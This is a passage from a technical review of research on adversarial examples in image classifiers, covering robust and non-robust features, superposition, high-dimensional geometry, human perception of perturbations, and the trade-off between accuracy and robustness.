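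Some of the experimental evidence should also count for less, because the attack leaves traces of robust features in the random-label images. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much a network could learn from these traces. Goh took the ten weighted sums that a robust linear model uses on CIFAR-10, verified their robustness by algebra, and trained a classifier on those ten numbers alone. The classifier got 23.5% of normal test images right after training on the random-label images, but only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule images.

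Goh compares the 23.5% with an overall accuracy of 88%, which is roughly what Ilyas and colleagues report for Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 their random-label network scored 63.3%, so the leak may account for a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, because a deep network might use leaked features that a linear one misses, although guessing alone would score 10%. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they built the fixed-rule set partly to avoid this leak, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly drive most of the accuracy on that set.

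### Useful for what?

A network trained on labelled images will exploit anything that goes with the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that predicting the label is not enough to make something a real feature. If someone plants a meaningless mark in every training picture of a cat, the mark predicts "cat" too, but nobody would call it a feature of cats. They propose that a real feature should also help in learning without labels, and they try three such methods: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of one picture; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove added noise.

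Li and colleagues trained each type of network, and an ordinary classifier, on images rebuilt from either a robust model or a standard one. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal description of the images and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary photographs. The score for each type of feature is the lowest of its four ratios. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. With labelled training alone, as in the original experiments, the two were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

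The gap is large, but the low score could reflect how faint the patterns are as much as how little useful information they carry. Images rebuilt from a standard model mostly show a random picture unrelated to their label. A network trained without labels has no signal that the faint patterns matter more than the visible scene, so it may well encode the scene and discard the patterns. Images rebuilt from a robust model do show what their label names. The comparison with a planted mark is also limited, because these patterns predict the labels of unaltered photographs.

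Li and colleagues' finding about transfer is harder to dispute. They found that attacks transfer well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks that learned in different ways, even when the architecture is the same. So two networks share non-robust features because they learned from the same data and in the same way, and the original account of transfer left out the second condition.

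Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, doubt that robust and non-robust features are separate. A non-robust feature might respond to a small piece of a visible pattern, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which predicts the label but which an attacker can easily alter. To test this, the researchers trained networks on the fixed-rule images and evaluated them on rebuilt images in which only robust features predict the label. If the faint patterns were artefacts unrelated to anything visible, these networks should do worse than guessing, because every robust feature they had learned would point to the wrong class.

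The networks did slightly better than guessing. On test images rebuilt from robust models, their accuracy ranged from 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and from 21.8% to 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but the networks had to overcome misleading robust features to beat chance, so the scores understate the overlap. This suggests that some of the apparent noise in an adversarial example consists of fragments of ordinary visual patterns.

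### How many attacks are bugs?

Nakkiran proved that bugs exist by hunting for them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, published in January 2026 by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, estimates how often a normal attack lands on one. Their measure rests on the assumption that copies of a network trained from different random starting points will learn the same predictive patterns but have different quirks. For each network under attack they trained four such copies and averaged their outputs, written $\tilde f$. They then compared the copies' average output before and after the attack:

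$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between real images with the two labels involved. A value of 1 means the copies' probabilities change as much as they would between, say, a real dog and a real cat, so the attack has changed patterns that all of them use. A value near 0 means the copies' probabilities barely change and the attack has exploited a bug.

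Crawford and colleagues first repeated the older experiments. Networks trained on the random-label and fixed-rule images scored 62.0% and 33.4% on normal CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% in 2019. When they built both training sets with Nakkiran's attack instead, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. They also found a new difference between the two kinds of attack. When they slightly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured the images, as they had during training, PGD's examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while Nakkiran's kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

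The main CIFAR-10 results come from a targeted PGD attack with 100 steps. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.05 on the measure.

| Training | L∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
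| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from a robust model | 3/255 | 42.2% | 27.8% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from a robust model | 8/255 | 2.0% | 6.4% |

On a standard network, about half of the successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, but almost none are at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that a bug often needs a smaller change than a non-robust feature, and that PGD uses the features once the budget is large enough. The pattern was similar on SVHN, a dataset of street-number images.

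Bugs still exist at 8/255, even though their share of what PGD finds is near zero. Nakkiran's attack, which looks for bugs on purpose, fooled a ResNet-18 on 98.6% of images at that budget. The 26.1% share for the adversarially trained network doesn't mean that adversarial training adds bugs. It makes both kinds of attack harder, so many fewer succeed. At 3/255, bugs fooled the standard network on roughly 30 of every 100 test images, while all attacks together fooled the adversarially trained network on fewer than 5.

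Bugs also appear to have a different cause. Around a bug, the loss forms a sharp, narrow pit, whereas around other adversarial examples it curves about as gently as around normal images. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when someone nudges the parameters themselves:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\nu\|<r} L(\theta+\nu, x, y)\Big]$$

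Here $\nu$ is the nudge and $r$ is its maximum size. At a budget of 1/255, this method cut the share of bugs from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. The features stayed as fragile as under ordinary training. The average L∞ change needed to disturb the predictive patterns was 0.013 in both cases, compared with 0.051 under adversarial training. This is evidence against earlier researchers' guess that the method works by encouraging robust features.

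The last two rows of the table concern one of the main pieces of evidence for the features account, the images rebuilt from a robust model. At 8/255, a network trained on these images is 2.0% accurate under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues had reported similarly weak results. They measured 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, with an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had published. With label-free learning and an L∞ budget of 4/255, they found almost no robustness. They took this as a sign that robust features alone cannot make a model robust.

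Crawford and colleagues found that leftover bugs could not explain the gap, since only 6.4% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.05. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again from images that were supposed to lack them. To check this, they rebuilt the images again from the network trained on the "robust" images. The results resembled the random starting pictures, as they do when the source is a standard model. They explain this using the overlap that Springer and colleagues found. If robust features contain fragile pieces, training on a particular dataset cannot force a network to use the whole features instead of just those pieces.

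The measure has weaknesses. Its cut-off of 0.05 is a choice, and Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and feature attacks lie on a continuum. They also treat the random-label set as if only non-robust features predicted its labels, but Goh's leak contradicts this. More fundamentally, the measure actually measures transfer. If separately trained networks could share a quirk, an attack on that quirk would count as an attack on a feature.

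### When a network stores more than it has room for

Networks may share quirks because of superposition. A layer with $d$ units has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than $d$ of them by letting their directions overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write down the cost. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has the direction $v_i$, of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

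$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It normally stays small because few features are present at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur in real data. Suppose feature $j$ is absent and fifty others each overlap with it by 0.1. Raising each of the fifty by 0.05 makes feature $j$ appear with a strength of $50 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.25$. Goodfellow and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to pixels rather than to the network's internal features.

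Elhage and colleagues noticed the link in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where the vulnerability of small networks closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension, but they were hesitant to say how much it mattered in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for one dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. When they trained the same networks adversarially, superposition fell.

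Gorton and Lewis have much weaker evidence for a real image network. No one knows how to turn superposition up or down in a ResNet-18, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there. They also could not count the features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a short list of features. The reconstruction errors were smaller for adversarially trained networks, and Gorton and Lewis see no explanation for this other than reduced superposition. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, object that nobody has tested the confounds of this indirect measure. An attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This would be expected if attackers exploit interference, but any sufficiently strange input might well increase the network's activity.

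The older theory may even explain why superposition decreases after adversarial training. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. The network dropped exactly the fragile features in tests on synthetic data, where the researchers had chosen in advance which features would be fragile. The decrease does not seem to be universal, since *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that on simple tasks, networks with ample capacity store more features when they train for robustness.

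Stevinson and colleagues claim less and show it more cleanly. In their toy task, each input holds separate evidence for each of several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. They can therefore recompute the true answer after every attack, which no one can do for a photograph. A linear network has to squeeze the evidence through fewer dimensions than there are classes. For such a network they prove that the best L2 attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is

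$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $w_k$ is the direction in which the network reads evidence for class $k$. PGD found nearly this direction by itself, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When they gave the network one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

They also varied which inputs tend to occur together. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations led every network to almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. The uncompressed network has no vulnerability in this task, so the vulnerability comes from compression, yet attacks transfer almost perfectly when correlations are strong. Transfer alone therefore does not prove that an attack has reversed a fragile pattern in the data. This weakens one argument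 for the features account, and the same problem affects the measure that Crawford and colleagues use.

This explanation is less well supported for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", consistent with how those classes overlapped in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

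Part of the 0.89 correlation probably follows from the setup, because both quantities depend on the same class directions and two dimensions leave few ways to move from "truck" to "car". With only two dimensions, the network was also just 58.7% accurate on normal images. But heavy weight decay, a common training penalty on large parameters, had a similar effect without a narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The ResNet-50s in the earlier experiments are easy to attack even though they have far more than ten dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, so overlap between classes in the last layer can hardly be the main reason. Features in earlier layers may overlap, but Stevinson and colleagues did not measure this in their main experiments. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

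### What high-dimensional geometry adds

Some theorems derive adversarial examples from the number of values in each input alone. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent random values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical image then lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from the centre. If a classifier divides the space in half with a flat boundary through the centre, about 95% of images lie within a distance of 2 from that boundary, so a change less than 4% as long as the image is enough to flip the label. No other way of dividing the space in half leaves more images farther than 2 from the boundary. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

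*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarizes similar results for points spread evenly over a sphere, a ball or a cube. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that the result for the cube requires only that a class take up less than half of the volume, a condition that almost any classifier with more than two classes meets.

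These results apply to every possible classifier, so they would limit any defence if photographs were spread out like this. But photographs fill only a tiny, structured part of the cube. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration on real datasets and concluded that it alone does not explain why existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that the theorems are no reason to give up on more robust ones.

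A newer geometric argument starts from the network instead of the data. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the images that a network accepts as members of a class vary in far more dimensions than the images a person would accept, so almost any photograph is close to some of them. This describes the mismatch well but doesn't explain why training produces it. Non-robust features are one possible explanation.

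### Which account covers which attacks

Non-robust features best explain adversarial examples that transfer between networks and can be used to train a new network to classify unmodified photographs. Most of the examples PGD finds on standard CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 seem to be of this kind. Non-robust features do not explain examples that fool one network but not separately trained copies of it. Those examples are bugs, and noisy labels, overfitting and a sharp loss surface all help to produce them. They matter most when the budget is very small, or when the attacker has full access to one network and doesn't need to fool any others.

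The superposition explanation applies to networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. It and the features account are rival explanations for attacks that transfer between networks, and nobody has yet distinguished the two in a full-sized image network. The idea that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples is still a conjecture. Concentration of measure would make some vulnerability unavoidable for data that is spread widely enough. For photographs, it mainly helps explain why such small changes can fool a network, but it doesn't explain why an attack on one network should produce the same wrong label in another.

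## Can people perceive the patterns that fool models?

People can perceive some of these patterns, and a few influence what people say they see, though usually much less than they influence a model. The claim that models use patterns that people don't could mean that people can't see the patterns because they are too faint or too fine, that people see them but give them no weight when deciding what a picture shows, or that people give them a little weight, which the rest of the picture normally outweighs. The formal definition of a non-robust feature doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

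### Detail that the eye misses

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, discuss a famous picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. In many attacks of this type, the adversarial change to the image is too small to alter any pixel as a monitor displays it. Nobody could see such a change, so people's failure to notice it reveals little about how they recognize objects.

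Ordinary photographs also contain useful detail that people miss. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture. Researchers have filtered ImageNet photographs to keep only the highest frequencies, which leaves images that look plain grey to people. A network trained and tested on these images still classified about 50% of them correctly, choosing from 1,000 classes. People miss the remaining detail because it is faint, and they can see it when the contrast is raised. The experiment shows that the photographs contain this information, but not that a network trained on normal photographs relies on it.

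In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which spatial frequencies people and networks use to recognise images by adding noise to one band of frequencies at a time. If noise in a band ruins recognition, the person or network must have been using that band. The 14 people and 76 networks all sorted grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories. People relied on a band from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, which is one octave wide because its highest frequency is double its lowest. The networks' bands were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, so noise both coarser and finer than the human band, which people could ignore, disrupted the networks.

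Subramanian and colleagues compared versions of one network that had received increasing amounts of adversarial training. As robustness rose, the band moved further from the human width. This is evidence against their suggestion that a network with a narrower, more human band would be harder to attack.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested this guess. They started with networks trained to make their internal activity resemble recordings from the human visual cortex, which makes them somewhat more robust. Among these networks and their controls, robustness correlated almost perfectly with reliance on the human band (a rank correlation of 0.98). They then trained other networks to favour that band by scrambling everything outside it in some of the training images. These networks became no more robust, and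 in some cases less. Training networks to favour low frequencies improved robustness only slightly, even though it changed their frequency use far more than the brain recordings had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, and that the robustness comes mainly from something else.

People miss some patterns that fool models because human eyesight is limited, but restricting a network to the detail a person can see isn't enough to make it robust.

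### Guessing the model's answer

Many adversarial patterns are visible to people. Zhou and Firestone ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people, most of whom guessed which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. The first experiment used 48 images that depict nothing in particular but that a network confidently labels as objects such as a pinwheel or a bagel. Two hundred people chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from another image. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

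A yellow-orange blob looks more like a bagel than like most randomly chosen objects, so the second experiment used the network's second choice as the alternative to its first, such as "pretzel" as the alternative to "bagel". People still tended to prefer the network's first choice on 71% of the images, down from 94% in the first experiment. When another group saw all 48 labels at once, the network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance. People could also often guess which wrong digit a network had read in an altered handwritten digit, although the alterations changed up to 14% of the pixels.

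Zhou and Firestone attribute the results to the difference between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier cannot express this difference because it must choose a label from its list for every picture. On this view, people see some of the patterns and can say what they resemble, but don't treat them as evidence of what is in the picture. Zhou and Firestone do not extend this explanation to every attack, and they doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture, even with only two labels to choose from.

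Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that the agreement between people and models is much weaker than it seems. They found that it varied a lot between people and between images, and that much of what remained looked like educated guessing from superficial cues such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. In five further experiments, they varied the images, the attack and the answer options, and agreement fell close to chance once they controlled for these factors.

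This seems a strong objection to the idea that people and networks recognize these images in the same way. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that some of the images share visible properties with the objects the networks report, because colour is one such property. But a guessing task can't show whether a pattern affects what people see when they haven't been asked to think like a machine.

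### Small effects on human choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial examples also affect people who have very little time to look. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and added a filter in front of the networks to blur images roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Changes of this size are visible, but people with unlimited time generally still name the original object. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

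A perturbation might increase people's errors just by degrading the picture. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which keeps its strength but has almost no effect on networks. More people did worse on the real attack than on the control for all three pairs of classes: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane, altered to make networks report a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the class the attack targeted more than half the time for all three pairs. Degrading the picture would make people less accurate, but it is hard to see why it would favour one particular wrong answer.

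Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, estimated the increase in errors over the upside-down control at 4 to 9 percentage points. The participant numbers match those of the 2018 experiment, so the estimate probably comes from the same data and shouldn't count as a replication. They also ran the cat and dog task without a time limit, and people made errors on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of control pictures. Part of the original effect may therefore come from perturbations that cover important parts of the animal.

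Their main experiments had no time limit and used smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 steps. People saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the copy that looked more like a given class. Since both copies show the same scene, the scene can't explain which one people chose. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far choices moved from 50% in the direction the networks predicted, averaged over all perturbation sizes.

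| The two copies | Question | People | Shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to seem more cat-like to networks, and one altered to seem less so | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| A picture altered towards a wrong class, and the same change mirrored left to right | Which is more like the wrong class? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| A picture altered towards one wrong class, and the same picture altered towards another | Which is more like the first class, or the second? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

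The last design is the most convincing. People's answers to the same pair of images changed with the question, so they can't simply have been choosing the sharper or less distorted copy. The questions were also close to nonsense, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, yet people's answers still leaned the way the networks predicted.

The effect is real but tiny. In this last experiment, with changes of only 2 steps, people followed the attack on 52% of trials, while a network that the attack had not been designed against followed it on 85.3%. The networks' responses also poorly predicted which pictures would influence people, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29. So people appear to give some of these patterns a little weight, but detecting this takes hundreds of people and a question they could not otherwise answer.

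Newer network designs may be slightly closer to human perception. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small neighbouring regions, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. When 396 people saw attacks made with both, they judged the self-attention version more like the target class about 60% to 63% of the time. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. But when each network's attacks were tested separately, they influenced people about equally, at 52.5% and 51.5%. In the noise experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, the network with the narrowest band also used self-attention, but its band was still more than twice as wide as the human one.

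### Small changes that people do notice

Standard networks may be a poor tool for finding the small changes that affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to search for them. They showed altered photographs for 200 milliseconds to 119 people, who picked one of nine animal categories. The changes had an L2 limit of 30, which is about 8% of the range of each value in an image if spread evenly. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130. Random changes of length 30 don't affect what people report.

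At that limit, changes designed with a standard network had almost no effect on people, but changes designed with an adversarially trained network led them to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target, within the same limit, had no effect. The results were nearly the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds.

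The contrast between the two kinds of network fits the features account well. To fool an adversarially trained network, an attacker has to alter robust features, which people also use. The match isn't complete, though, because people needed a change about twice as large as the network did for the same disruption.

It is less clear that these people were fooled. If most viewers call an altered picture of a dog a crab, the picture may now contain more evidence of a crab than of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues could treat the answers people give with unlimited time as correct, but here longer viewing, at least up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference. At an L2 distance of 30, the original label may no longer be correct for many images.

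The result for standard networks seems to conflict with the slight influence that Veerabadran and colleagues found. The tasks probably explain much of this, because the original picture dominates when people name an animal, but not when they compare two copies of the picture. The attacks also differed. Gaziv and colleagues used one standard network at a time, so some of their attacks may have been bugs, which would have little effect on people. In an informal example from Elsayed and colleagues, a cat altered to look like a dog looked less dog-like as they used fewer networks to create the attack.

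### Could people be missing something real?

Human perception has served as the standard so far, but Buckner (2020) argues in the philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that people may be the ones who overlook a real pattern. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to most people. The contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them would misunderstand the birds' mating displays. Evolution gave people a sense of similarity that was useful to their ancestors, and there is no reason to expect it to pick out every pattern worth knowing. Buckner speculates that networks which predict how proteins fold may succeed partly by using such patterns, spread across the whole molecule and hard for a person to grasp.

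If that is right, a model that uses an invisible pattern is not simply mistaken. But Buckner also warns against concluding that a pattern is real because it predicts well. Researchers had been choosing between signal and noise, and he adds a third possibility, the artefact, which the method of observation produces. For example, a viewer can use a lens flare in a photo to work out where the light was, even though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner describes cycling through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shapes he saw predicted the forest perfectly, but they were not part of it.

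He proposes several ways to tell whether a pattern is an artefact. If researchers can trace it to a design choice, and it disappears when they change that choice, it is probably an artefact. This happened with the checkerboard textures in early computer-generated images, which came from the step size of one operation. A pattern is also suspect if only one method of learning finds it. Finally, researchers can alter a pattern and see what else changes. If altering a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, the pattern would be hard to dismiss.

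By these tests, the evidence on whether the non-robust features used by image networks are artefacts is mixed. Different architectures pick up many of the same features, which suggests that they are not artefacts. However, Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways, which is evidence that they are. The experiments on human choices give some further support to the view that the features are not artefacts, since the human visual system works very differently from these networks, but the effects are small. Intervention is harder to apply to photographs, because changing a picture's pixels does not change the animal in it. Buckner adds that the answer may depend on the purpose, since a film director who wants lens flares has no reason to call them artefacts.

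Even a real pattern can be unreliable when someone wants to deceive. A bird that judges a mate by its plumage is using a real regularity, but it would be wrong if someone dyed the feathers. Similarly, Buckner's argument can justify a model's use of faint patterns in ordinary photographs, but not in pictures an attacker may have altered.

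## Does robustness cost accuracy?

In practice, making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy. Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack, but on most image datasets the model classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than one trained in the ordinary way, and its accuracy under attack is lower still. Nobody has shown that these losses are unavoidable for photographs.

People who speak of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can mean quite different things:

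- No classifier for the task is both accurate and robust.
- Such a classifier exists, but learning it takes more data or computation than developers have.
- The data and computation are sufficient, but current training methods miss it.

If no such classifier exists, a developer has to choose between accuracy and robustness. Otherwise, more data or better training could deliver both.

### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

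Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task for which they could prove that no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

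Let $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a variance of 1, so its sign is right only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

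An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift all the weak features by that much against the label, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
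| Strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Combining the strong and weak features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the label and the strong feature are both +1, and the attacker makes the weak features look like those of a −1. The result looks exactly like an unaltered −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. In ordinary data, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right 5% of the time. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, the same conflict arises 95% of the time, but the strong feature is right. Robust accuracy is therefore at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$, even if all the classifier's errors on ordinary data fall where they help most.

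In general, a classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an L∞ budget of $2\eta$ or more. With $p = 0.95$, a standard accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% the limit is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using the strong feature alone. More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier designed with complete knowledge of how the data arises.

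The result depends heavily on the attacker's budget. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues also found signs of the same conflict in real images. When they had few training images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered standard accuracy. In another test on MNIST, linear classifiers trained in the ordinary way could be robust if they used only features that correlated well with the label. Adding weaker features raised standard accuracy and reduced robustness.

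*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that, under its own definition, the attacked inputs in the constructed task are not adversarial examples. In the numerical example, the shifted weak features are such strong evidence for the other label that anyone who knew how the data is generated would almost always choose that label, whatever the strong feature showed. On this view, the attacker has changed the correct answer, so a classifier that changes its answer too has made no mistake. Tsipras and colleagues keep the original label by definition. That makes sense for a photograph as long as people still see the same object, but the constructed task has no equivalent of a human observer.

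### Are real images like this?

Robustness may not require a loss of accuracy, at least at the perturbation budgets researchers normally use. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances.

| Collection | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual attack budget |
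|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Excluding a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures, any two images with different labels are more than twice the attacker's budget apart, so an attacker can't move either one halfway to the other.

If this holds for all images of each class, a robust and perfectly accurate classifier must exist. Suppose that any two classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker can move an image by less than $r$. The altered image is then less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class. The following classifier, which picks the nearest class, is right every time:

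$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible images of class $i$. The classes in the task of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated in this way, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the bell curves of the weak features overlap. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the trade-off seen in image classification is not intrinsic.

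That conclusion is stronger than the measurements support. The paper measured distances only between the images in each collection, and it acknowledges that other images of two classes might lie closer together, though the test images suggest that such pairs are rare. A developer also doesn't have every possible image of a frog. With only a training set, the closest a developer can get to $g$ is a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image, which is a poor way to recognise photographs.

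L∞ separation is also easy to achieve. Two photographs are at least 0.2 apart if a single colour value differs by 0.2, and even two pictures of frogs normally differ by that much somewhere. So the measurements remove one reason to think an accurate and robust classifier is impossible, but they show little about how hard it would be to find one.

Some point to humans as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that humans are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that humans ignore.

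### Robust learning can need more data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, a training set large enough for accuracy may be too small for robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for two overlapping clouds of points, one for each label, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018).

In a numerical version of this setting, each example has 10,000 inputs. The centre of one cloud has a value of +1 or −1 for each input, the centre of the other cloud has the opposite signs, and every input has normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. A developer sees one labelled example and uses it as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing its signs if the label is −1. On new examples, the score is on the correct side of zero by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

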